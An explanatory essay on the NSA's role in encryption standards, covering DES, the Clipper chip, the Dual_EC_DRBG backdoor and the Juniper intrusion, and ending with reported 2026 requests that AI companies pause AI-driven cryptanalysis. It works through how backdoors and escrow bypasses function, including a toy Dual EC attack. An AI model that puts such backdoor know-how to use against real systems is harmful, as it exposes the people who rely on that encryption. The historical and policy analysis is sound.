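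The explanation came from two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who around 1990 published a new way of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in a known way, and follows that difference instead of the messages themselves.

Mixing in the key does not affect that difference. For example, the messages 0110 and 0011 differ in the second and fourth bits. Mixing in the key 1010 flips each bit where the key has a 1, which gives 1100 and 1001, and these still differ in the same two bits. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key, until it reaches an S-box. The S-box is a table whose output depends on the actual bits, but if it usually turns one input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can guess the result and continue to the next round. A long enough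 run of correct guesses reveals bits of the key.

IBM had chosen its tables to make those guesses fail. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally published the rules. Under one of them, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a given difference may produce the same output difference, so a guess at one table is right at most a quarter of the time. Other rules make a difference spread to several tables at once. The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that involved three neighbouring tables in every second round and worked 35 times in 8,192. Biham and Shamir's attack had to get that pattern through twelve rounds, which means succeeding six times in a row:

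(8,192 ÷ 35)^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 attempts.

That is also roughly the number of messages the attack requires, by Coppersmith's account. The attacker would have to choose all of these messages, more than a million gigabytes in total, and get the victim's machine to encrypt them. Brute force takes more calculations, but attackers can do them on their own equipment, so it remained the more practical attack.

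Coppersmith, who had helped to design the tables, confirmed that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES and is hardly a neutral witness, but anyone can check the published tables against the published rules, and Biham and Shamir had already found that small changes to DES made it much easier to attack. The NSA's share of the credit is less clear. Coppersmith presents the defense mainly as IBM's work, while the agency's history describes the two strengthening the tables together.

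The tables had a weakness against linear cryptanalysis, an attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s and that needed less text than Biham and Shamir's. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the design criteria did not include the rule that would have protected best against it. The NSA may not have known about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it may have known and not told IBM. Coppersmith still judged the attack much harder to carry out than brute force.

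Keeping the DES design rules secret protected American codebreaking. Coppersmith writes that disclosure would have weakened the country's "competitive advantage" in cryptography. But the secrecy also left designers elsewhere without warning of the attack that DES had been built to resist. The Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and between 1988 and 1990 researchers broke versions of it with much the same attack, which compares pairs of messages. The NSA had strengthened the American standard without giving up a method of reading other ciphers, which is about as well as one agency can serve both missions. However, the secrecy left DES itself under suspicion for nearly twenty years.

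### What the Senate found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the allegations in late 1977. Its staff interviewed people from the NSA, the bureau, IBM and elsewhere, analysed more than 200 pages of documents, and published a short unclassified summary in April 1978. The committee cleared the NSA of the main charge, that it had planted a secret "trapdoor" in the cipher, and found that the agency "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". It said that IBM had made all the relevant decisions and agreed that the key was long enough for commercial use. The committee also found that the NSA had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".

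The committee's finding about tampering has held up well. Academics attacked DES for decades and never found a trapdoor. The public summary's account of the key length is accurate, but it leaves out the most important part. According to the NSA's own history, the agency asked for 48 bits while looking for a cipher it might still be able to break. A reader of the summary would think the NSA had only given a technical opinion about how many bits were enough. The committee may have covered the request in its classified study. Investigators who look only for sabotage can clear an agency whose competing interest affected the result.

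The committee also reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES was adequate for at least five to ten years. That estimate was reasonable, but people went on using DES for much longer. The bureau had promised to review the standard every five years, and it renewed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. By March 1994, according to the NSA's history, there were 1,952 products in 33 countries.

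The NSA doesn't deserve all the blame for this. In 1987 it proposed a more sophisticated replacement, but banks had invested heavily in DES and asked the government not to replace it. Diffie writes that "cryptosystems have nine lives", because people who have paid for the equipment find reasons to keep it. The short key also put old messages at risk, since anyone who had recorded encrypted traffic in the 1970s could decrypt it once the machines needed to break it became cheap enough.

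### Congress puts civilians in charge

Successive presidents disagreed about who should set civilian standards. President Jimmy Carter gave the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, responsibility for protecting sensitive information that did not concern national security, and the NSA fought the decision. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that shifted responsibility to the NSA. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memorandum that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, which put its director in charge of the security of "all U.S. information systems". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, obtained the memorandum and quotes it in a document titled *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

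Congress reversed this with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which made the bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in federal computers, "drawing on the technical advice and assistance" of the NSA "where appropriate". The final text, *Public Law 100-235* (1988), also required the bureau to do its own research into the systems' vulnerabilities. The NSA remained responsible for the government's classified and military systems.

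On paper, then, the civilian body decided and the NSA advised. For the AI threshold, Executive Order 14409 comes close to reversing those roles.

The bureau's right to decide gave it less control than it seemed to, because the NSA knew far more about cryptography. The Senate committee had noted that the National Science Foundation, which pays for academic research, regarded the NSA as the only place in government with competent cryptographers. An office without its own experts can reject advice but may not know when it should. The law also let the bureau use the NSA's "work products", which could include an entire cipher. Five years after the law took effect, the government announced a plan to put an NSA cipher in people's telephones.

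### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch by promising to buy many of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the DES version. Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, learned of the plan from The New York Times.

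The Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993, used an NSA cipher called Skipjack. Its 80-bit key made brute-force attacks infeasible, but the NSA kept the design classified. The chip had an openly advertised backdoor, called key escrow, in which the government held a copy of every chip's key. Companies could freely export products that used Clipper, whereas American law treated other strong encryption as a weapon and required an export licence.

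Before two phones could talk securely, each chip sent a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained three things:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the key for that call, which the chip had encrypted with its own permanent key (80 bits)
- a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits)

The chip encrypted the whole block with another key that all Clipper chips shared. Police tapping a call would decrypt the block, read the chip's serial number and take it to two agencies, each of which held half the information needed to reconstruct that chip's permanent key. With both halves, the police could recover the key for the call and listen. Splitting the key meant neither agency could eavesdrop alone.

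The scheme depended on people sending a genuine block, so a chip would not decrypt anything until it had received one that looked valid. But the receiving chip didn't have the sending chip's permanent key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the encrypted call key inside the block was real.

Blaze found a way to exploit the 16-bit checksum with the NSA's help. The agency invited Blaze to its headquarters, supplied a computer card that used the same escrow system, and agreed that Blaze could publish the results. A 16-bit checksum has only 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes the test. Blaze's program tried random blocks on the card until one worked. A phone or computer that did this could communicate with ordinary Clipper devices using Skipjack at full strength, while the police recovered a useless key. A 32-bit checksum would have required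 65,536 times as many attempts.

The New York Times put the discovery on its front page in 1994. An AT&T spokesman argued that the attack suited stored data and email, and that users of the telephone version couldn't access the block to change it. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its "basic design objective" of secure communication that allowed lawful wiretaps, and that private buyers were free not to use it. This defense has some merit, since a criminal who wanted to avoid escrow could more easily use a different product. But one of the main objections to Clipper was that if criminals could avoid it, the government would mostly hold the keys of law-abiding people.

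Blaze doubts that a better checksum would have saved the chip. Software could increasingly encrypt data for almost nothing, while Clipper required buyers to pay for special hardware. The government's store of keys would have been a tempting target for thieves and foreign spies. Customers also had to trust a cipher they could not examine, from an agency whose job was to break ciphers. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on the system. By the end of the decade, the government had abandoned key escrow and relaxed the export rules.

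The fear behind Clipper also seems to have been exaggerated, at least for ordinary police work. According to the official wiretap report for 2010, investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze attributes this to their use of other methods, usually getting the unencrypted message from a computer at one end. The report did not cover the NSA's foreign targets, so it provides little evidence about them.

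Clipper was a more intrusive scheme than DES, but also a more honest one. The government had told everyone about the backdoor, so customers could decide whether to accept it, and almost all of them refused. With DES, the NSA's interest in a shorter key was secret, and the cipher became the most widely used in the world. (Another federal standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, may have had a backdoor that nobody announced.)

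### A published cipher and a secret benchmark

The NSA's AI threshold raises a similar problem, but outsiders have less evidence to examine. Once the bureau had published DES, anyone could count the bits in the key, and Diffie saw almost immediately that it was too short. Outsiders took about fifteen years longer to understand the S-boxes, and their work helped the agency by showing that the suspicious tables made the cipher stronger. The NSA can't expect the same vindication for its AI threshold, even if the threshold is perfectly fair, because outsiders never see the benchmark and so can't check it.

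Clipper is a closer match than DES to the classified AI benchmark, since its Skipjack cipher was also secret. But Blaze had a working device and could repeatedly send it blocks to see which ones it accepted. An AI developer can't submit one model after another to the benchmark and study the results, and learns only what officials choose to share.

A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, so publishing DES did its users very little harm. Publication would do more damage to a hacking benchmark, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the NSA publish its current test merely because the National Bureau of Standards published DES.

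The agency could release old tests instead. It declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, and it could also declassify benchmark tasks that are no longer in use and reveal no working exploits. Researchers could then run old models on these tasks and judge whether the threshold had been sensible. Their findings would probably come too late to help the affected developers. DES was still widely used when the 1998 machine broke it, more than twenty years after its publication, but few people will still be using a 2026 model in five years.

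## How a random number generator with a possible backdoor became a federal standard

In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included an NSA algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG. Whoever chose the algorithm's constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. NIST was free to reject the algorithm, but it kept it even after outside cryptographers warned of a possible backdoor. It gave the algorithm up only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's work on encryption.

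### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

An encryption key is a number that an attacker must not be able to guess. If a program took its keys from the time of day in seconds, there would be only 86,400 possible keys. A laptop could try them all almost instantly, however strong the cipher was.

Computers follow instructions exactly, so they are bad at producing random numbers. They collect a little real randomness from physical events, such as the timing of keystrokes, and a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the computer needs. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. For each request, it calculates an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can repeat the calculation and get every later output.

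Some of a random number generator's outputs become public. When a browser connects to a secure website, each side sends the other a fresh random number unencrypted, partly to stop an eavesdropper from replaying messages from an earlier connection. The same generator may then produce the connection's secret key. A generator is therefore safe only if nobody can work out its internal state from a public output.

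### Two points on a curve

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, as do the certificates involved in the Windows flaw that the NSA reported in 2020. The curve is a set of points, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* is 256 bits long, but, as with the certificates, it has no practical way to recover *s* from *sP*.

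The standard gives two public points, *P* and *Q*. The state *s* is a secret 256-bit number. If *x*(…) means the *x* coordinate of a point, and *s*₀ is the starting state, the generator works like this:

- new state: *s*₁ = *x*(*s*₀*P*)
- output: *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*), without its first 16 bits
- next state: *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*)

An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of the *x* coordinate of *s*₁*Q* and wants that of *s*₁*P*. As Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in a 2007 conference talk, the two are always related. The curve has a prime number of points, so there must be some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who knows *d* can calculate

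*d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*,

and the *x* coordinate of *s*₁*P* is the next state.

The 16 missing bits are a small obstacle because, like Clipper's checksum, they have only 65,536 possible values, and the attacker can try them all. About half give no point on the curve. For each of the others, the attacker uses the curve's equation to find the *y* coordinate, then multiplies the point by *d* to get a candidate for the next state. The attacker then runs the generator forward from each candidate and keeps the one whose output matches the next real output.

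A tiny curve makes the attack easier to follow. Take the equation *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, keep only the remainder after dividing by 17, and let *Q* be the point (5, 1). The multiples of *Q* have these *x* coordinates:

| Point | *Q* | 2*Q* | 3*Q* | 4*Q* | 5*Q* | 6*Q* | 7*Q* | 8*Q* | 9*Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

From 10*Q* to 18*Q* the same values repeat in reverse order, 19*Q* is the curve's version of zero, and 20*Q* is *Q* again. Let the secret number be *d* = 3, so that *P* = 3*Q*. This generator publishes only the last digit of each *x* coordinate, to imitate the missing bits.

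Suppose the state is 6. The generator calculates 6*Q*, whose *x* coordinate is 16, and publishes the digit 6. Its next state is the *x* coordinate of 6*P* = 18*Q*, which is 5. From that state it publishes 9, the *x* coordinate of 5*Q*.

An attacker who sees the first digit, 6, knows that the full coordinate was either 6 or 16. If it was 6, the point was 2*Q*, and multiplying by 3 gives 6*Q*. The next state would then be 16 and the next digit 0. If it was 16, the point was 6*Q*, and multiplying by 3 gives 18*Q*, for a next state of 5 and a next digit of 9. When the 9 appears, the attacker knows that the state is 5 and can predict that a 0 will follow. (Each *x* coordinate belongs to two mirror-image points, but both lead to the same next state.)

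With 19 points, anyone can find *d* by trial and error, but the real curve has about 10^77, too many to search. The person who picks the points can avoid the search by choosing a secret number *e*, publishing *Q* = *eP*, and calculating *d* from *e* with simple arithmetic. In the example, *d* is 3 and *e* is 13, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. An honest designer can instead derive *Q* from a public phrase by a fixed recipe, so that nobody knows *d*. Without the recipe, outsiders can't tell which method the designer used.

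### From a banking committee to NIST

Dual EC reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for American banks under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). X9 began work on random numbers in 1998 and made little progress. According to NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, the project eventually became mainly a US government effort, run by NIST and the NSA with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency (Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*). The draft first included Dual EC in 2003. X9's documents were not freely available, so few academics could check them.

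The American delegation took the algorithm to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that same year. ISO had nearly finished its own random number standard, which did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) found that only the United States objected to the whole document, attaching a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC and the NSA's points. In 2005, ISO published a standard that contained the algorithm. According to The New York Times, NSA memos described the agency's effort to push the standard internationally as "a challenge in finesse".

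Kelsey, who worked at NIST, was one of the federal version's two listed authors. In notes on a draft, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone with the right mathematical background, such as "one of the NSA guys", to check the passage. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, a contractor who had presented Dual EC publicly, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said it could have been generated by a public method, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he hadn't understood why this mattered.

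In January 2005, two mathematicians at the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent that described the backdoor and ways to prevent it. Ferguson raised the problem with the X9 committee that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them.

NIST could have made a new *Q* by the open recipe. Instead, it added an appendix explaining how users could make their own points, but recommended the NSA's and required them for certification. A company that made its own points, which was safer, therefore couldn't get that version certified, and federal agencies generally have to buy certified products. As far as Kelsey knew in 2013, nobody had used the appendix.

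Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and in early 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that its output was measurably biased. Discarding more bits would have reduced the bias and closed the possible backdoor. If the generator had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, an attacker would have had 2^128 candidates to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed and published the standard in June 2006.

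A revision in March 2007 made the attack easier. The original version let a program mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often broke the link between a public output and the next state. The revised version updated the state once more at the end of each request, which restored the link, though an attacker still had to guess any extra data. The stated purpose of the extra update was to protect an earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given the same protection without helping an attacker.

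In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson made the attack public in their conference talk, describing a possible backdoor without accusing the NSA of using one. Schneier repeated the warning in a November article, *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, and advised against using the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the algorithm. Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator.

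### The RSA contract

In 2004, two years before NIST approved Dual EC, the security company RSA made it the default generator in BSAFE, a package of encryption software that other companies built into their products. More than 50 NIST-certified products or components eventually included the algorithm, though many of them probably never used it.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products, which is different from denying the payment. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that it was unclear what the company was denying.

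RSA has a partial defense, because it adopted Dual EC before the earliest known description of the backdoor and could reasonably have thought that the NSA was paying to have its own preferred generator supported. But RSA kept Dual EC as the default for six years after the 2007 warning, while its customers relied on it to keep track of such warnings. The reported contract is more damaging to the NSA, because an agency that wanted the algorithm only for its own equipment had little reason to pay to make it everyone's default.

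### Whether the attack works in real products

In theory, the attack needs only 30 consecutive bytes of output, but real programs may reveal fewer, or in an order that makes the attack harder. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested the attack on TLS, the protocol that protects secure websites. They didn't know the secret number for the NSA's points, so they replaced the points in several software packages with their own. Using a small cluster with 16 processors, they tried to recover the generator's state from the public part of a connection.

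| Software | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for the C language | 2.4 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, several connections observed | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, one connection observed | 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, if only the exact microsecond is unknown | 83 minutes |

The C version of BSAFE was easy to attack because it revealed 30 consecutive bytes, which left 16 bits to guess. The Java version revealed 28 bytes, which left 32 bits, or 65,536 times as many possibilities. OpenSSL's Dual EC code contained a bug that stopped it from working at all, so the researchers had to repair it first, and probably nobody had ever used it.

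An attacker could also record encrypted traffic and break it later. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal, Extended Random, that would have made TLS connections reveal more random bytes and so might have supplied the missing ones. The stated reason was that the public random numbers should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues found no known attack that this would prevent, but it would have cut the computation needed for the Dual EC attack by a factor of about 65,000 in cases like BSAFE for Java. No standards body adopted it, although BSAFE included it as an option.

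Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and carry out the attack, and that nobody had. The researchers had posted their results from such an attack the month before.

### What is proved and what is inferred

The mathematics proves that *d* exists and that anyone who knows it can predict Dual EC's output. The 2014 experiments proved that such a person could have decrypted real connections. NIST's records show that the NSA supplied the points, but none of this evidence proves that the NSA knew *d*.

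The evidence that the NSA engineered the flaw is circumstantial but strong. A document that Snowden leaked described a "SIGINT Enabling" programme, whose aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial encryption and influencing standards. The New York Times reported in September 2013 that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw. The article didn't name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 NIST standard with a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007, and only Dual EC fits that description. The agency had also blocked the open method for generating *Q*, opposed the fix for the bias, and supported a change to TLS that would have helped an attacker. Each decision might have an innocent explanation, but it is unlikely that all of them favoured the backdoor by chance.

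George, giving the NSA's side, said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. George added that it had no objection to others using different points. This is a plausible reason for generating the points in secret, and the NSA could have destroyed *d* afterwards. But it does not explain why Johnson couldn't discuss the open recipe.

Another piece of evidence in the agency's favour is that the NSA recommended against keeping Certicom's application secret when the US patent office sent it to the Defense Department for a security review. An agency with a backdoor to protect might have wanted to suppress the document. But the inventors would have learned from a secrecy order that they had found something important. By the time the NSA answered in April 2007, the application had also been on the internet for nine months, although hardly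 anyone noticed it until 2013.

Anyone who published *d* would prove that the backdoor exists, because a computer can quickly check whether *dQ* equals *P*. The NSA, however, can't prove that it doesn't know *d*. It could have avoided this problem by choosing *P* and *Q* with a published method that others could reproduce.

### The intruder in Juniper's software

The NSA uses the phrase "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for a weakness that it can exploit and others can't. Dual EC looks like a good example, because a foreign spy agency could find *d* only by solving a problem whose difficulty much of modern encryption depends on. If there were no other risk, the NSA could have served its offensive mission with little harm to its defensive one.

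But instead of finding *d*, a rival could change *Q*. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that someone had put unauthorised code into the software of its NetScreen devices, which businesses and the US government used to connect offices over encrypted links. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter version of their 2016 paper, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what had happened from dozens of old versions of the software.

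Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own *Q* in place of the NSA's. A second generator was supposed to process the output before it left the device, which would have blocked the attack, but by default it never ran. The two generators shared a counter. The second ran only while the counter was below 32, and running Dual EC set it to 32. The same release lengthened the public random numbers from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes, so the old length would also have prevented the attack.

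In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with another point. No test of the generator's output could have revealed the change. The intruder could then presumably decrypt many of the connections, while anyone who had known the secret number for Juniper's original point lost that ability. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years. The researchers confirmed the attack by buying a device, installing their own point and decrypting connections they had recorded.

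Juniper's engineers appear to have made the 2008 changes themselves. The company has never explained why it chose Dual EC or how it generated its point, and its first repair in 2015 only restored the original point. The NSA's design made the break-in far more valuable, though the agency is not directly responsible for a programming error or a break-in at another company. The intruder had only to replace a few constants, whereas adding a backdoor to a sound generator usually requires extensive changes that a reviewer might notice.

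### NIST's review of its own mistake

Days after the 2013 reports, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC. In April 2014 it published a draft of the standard that omitted the algorithm. NIST also asked its outside advisers to investigate, and they recruited a panel of seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest. Nobody from the NSA attended the panel's main meeting.

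The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes the experts' individual reports. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that Dual EC contained an NSA backdoor. He believed NIST had acted in good faith but had "deferred extensively to NSA". At the time, NIST had nobody on its staff with expertise in elliptic curves. Cerf thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves, but agreed NIST needed enough mathematicians to judge an algorithm without depending on the NSA.

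NIST's staff told the panel that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. The answer to the first question depended on how much they trusted the NSA, but they could answer the second from the mathematics. The second kind of question also suits the AI threshold. People could agree on whether the rules would allow an NSA director to favour the agency's hackers, even if they disagreed about whether to trust General Rudd.

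The panel also examined the agreement between NIST and the NSA. The 1989 version required NIST to submit proposed security techniques to a joint working group before publication, and either agency could take a dispute as far as the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten warned that this might have amounted to an NSA veto. A 2010 revision dropped the dispute procedure but kept the review.

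The advisory committee recommended that NIST keep consulting the NSA, provided it could assess the advice and reject it when necessary. NIST (2015) responded with an extra $6 million for its work on cryptography and related security, more outside research, an appeals process, and a promise to publish comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also began to revise the agreement. Another new rule requires NIST to list NSA employees who help write a standard as its authors. NIST had sometimes previously mentioned them only in the acknowledgements. It published the final rules in March 2016, and Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described them as part of an effort to rebuild trust.

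These rules would make another Dual EC easier to spot, but they rely on someone at NIST being able to recognise it. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, told other cryptographers that the procedural changes were mostly not enough. Kelsey put more hope in independent expertise and a different culture at NIST, including an awareness that well-funded attackers might target the standards process. Expertise and culture are easier to lose than a written rule, especially when budgets shrink.

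### Simon, Speck and the open competition

The damage extended to the NSA's defensive work. In June 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, such as sensors, that lack the computing power for ordinary encryption. It proposed both to ISO. After the Snowden disclosures, delegates from several allied countries suspected that the agency was promoting ciphers it knew how to break, and some complained that it hadn't properly explained its design choices. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but in 2018 ISO dropped both from its planned standard for lightweight encryption.

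Outsiders had found no practical attack on the full versions of either cipher, and a separate ISO committee approved them for radio tags later that year. They may well have been good designs. The NSA's unexplained changes to DES had turned out to strengthen it, so a delegate in 2013 might have given the agency the benefit of the doubt, but after Dual EC the same secrecy counted against the agency.

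NIST took a more open approach to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. In 2016 it invited anyone to submit a design, and 69 designs entered the first round. Teams had to publish their methods and explain their choices, and anyone could attack the designs. In 2022 researchers broke two of the candidates that had got furthest. One attack took a weekend on a laptop, and the other took about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. They are among the replacements that, in December 2026, the NSA was urging sensitive networks to adopt faster.

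The NSA can still influence an open competition, because NIST consults the agency and makes the final choice. Bernstein, who had helped to design several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of those consultations. But an agency that wants to plant a weakness has to get it past rival teams who are looking for one. NIST had run such a competition before it accepted Dual EC, choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard, the replacement for DES, in 2000.

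But competitions are slow. The post-quantum competition took nearly eight years to produce its first standards, while the executive order gave officials 60 days to set up a test of AI models.

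## The 2026 request that AI companies pause cryptography research

In autumn 2026 the NSA asked the leading American AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption, according to several news reports. The companies had told the government that unreleased models were finding such weaknesses. The NSA has neither confirmed nor denied making the request.

If the reports are right, the request is the most direct test so far of the NSA's conflict of interest. A model that scores well on a hacking benchmark might become useful to the agency's spies, but finding new ways to break encryption is its codebreakers' job. Under one reported proposal, the NSA would also see the companies' discoveries before anyone else.

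### What happened, and who confirms it

Most of the evidence comes from three news reports that don't name their sources. The New York Times published the first on December 3, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised it the next day. VandeHei wrote the second for Axios. The third came from Reuters, and Geo News ran it as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The companies and the government have confirmed other parts of the story.

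| Date (2026) | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the government about unexpected progress against encryption | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm reporting weaknesses but give no dates; VandeHei reports the rest |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | Reported, from one source |
| November | Google brings its research almost to a standstill | Reported, from two sources |
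| By late November | OpenAI pauses similar work | Reported |
| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announce that AI companies have found weaknesses | Confirmed |
| December 3 | NIST urges a faster switch to new encryption | Confirmed |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish a joint statement about their discoveries | Confirmed |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings | Reported, from two sources |
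| December 8 | The NSA responds to the reports | The NSA denies slowing technology but doesn't address the request |

The dates of the pauses are uncertain. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes the October pause to OpenAI, while *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) puts OpenAI's pause in November. Both summarise Reuters, which gave no month for OpenAI. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

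On November 30, during its reported pause, Anthropic also published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The company may have finished them before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on the older encryption that people use today.

The NSA's denial is narrow. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quoted the agency as saying that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and that it was protecting the companies from foreign spies so they could develop their technology "at full speed". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the agency did not immediately answer a request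 for further comment. The request and the denial could both be genuine, because an official could believe that a pause in one small field leaves AI as a whole at full speed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to confirming the request. On a December 6 podcast, he called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and defended the government's right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results.

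### What the models found

In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption. They did not name any algorithms. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

Soghoian collected outsiders' guesses about which encryption is affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from everyone else.

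Cryptographers call a method broken once someone finds an attack that is faster than the best known one, even if it is still impractical to carry out. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose an AI model found one that takes 2^100. A machine that could perform a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. But if a further improvement cut the work to 2^80 steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks.

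These figures are invented, but a partial break of this kind would explain why officials seemed to disagree about the danger. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly stated that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That same day, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) pointed out, the NSA alone called them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both statements could be true of an attack that is impractical today but likely to improve. Such an attack would also fit VandeHei's report that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

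NIST told the public less than the NSA did. In a December 3 statement, it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards. Soghoian noted that the statement named no algorithms and appeared to discuss only Anthropic's published work on lattices. According to VandeHei, the companies had told CAISI, part of NIST, about their progress. It is not known whether NIST's own cryptographers have seen the secret findings.

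### Buying time or keeping an advantage

The defensive case for secrecy is that replacing encryption takes years, and spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a way to break them. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how much is at risk. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until its sender switches to stronger encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy can break the old kind. The enemy will eventually read, while it still matters, traffic sent over a period of

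*x* + *y* − *z* years.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, it will switch to new encryption in two, and an enemy will break its present encryption in six. Then 10 + 2 − 6 = 6 years of records are exposed, four of which the hospital has already sent. A pause that delayed the enemy by a year would protect one year of records, and so would switching a year sooner. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, and during a pause the companies would not be developing new attacks for it to steal.

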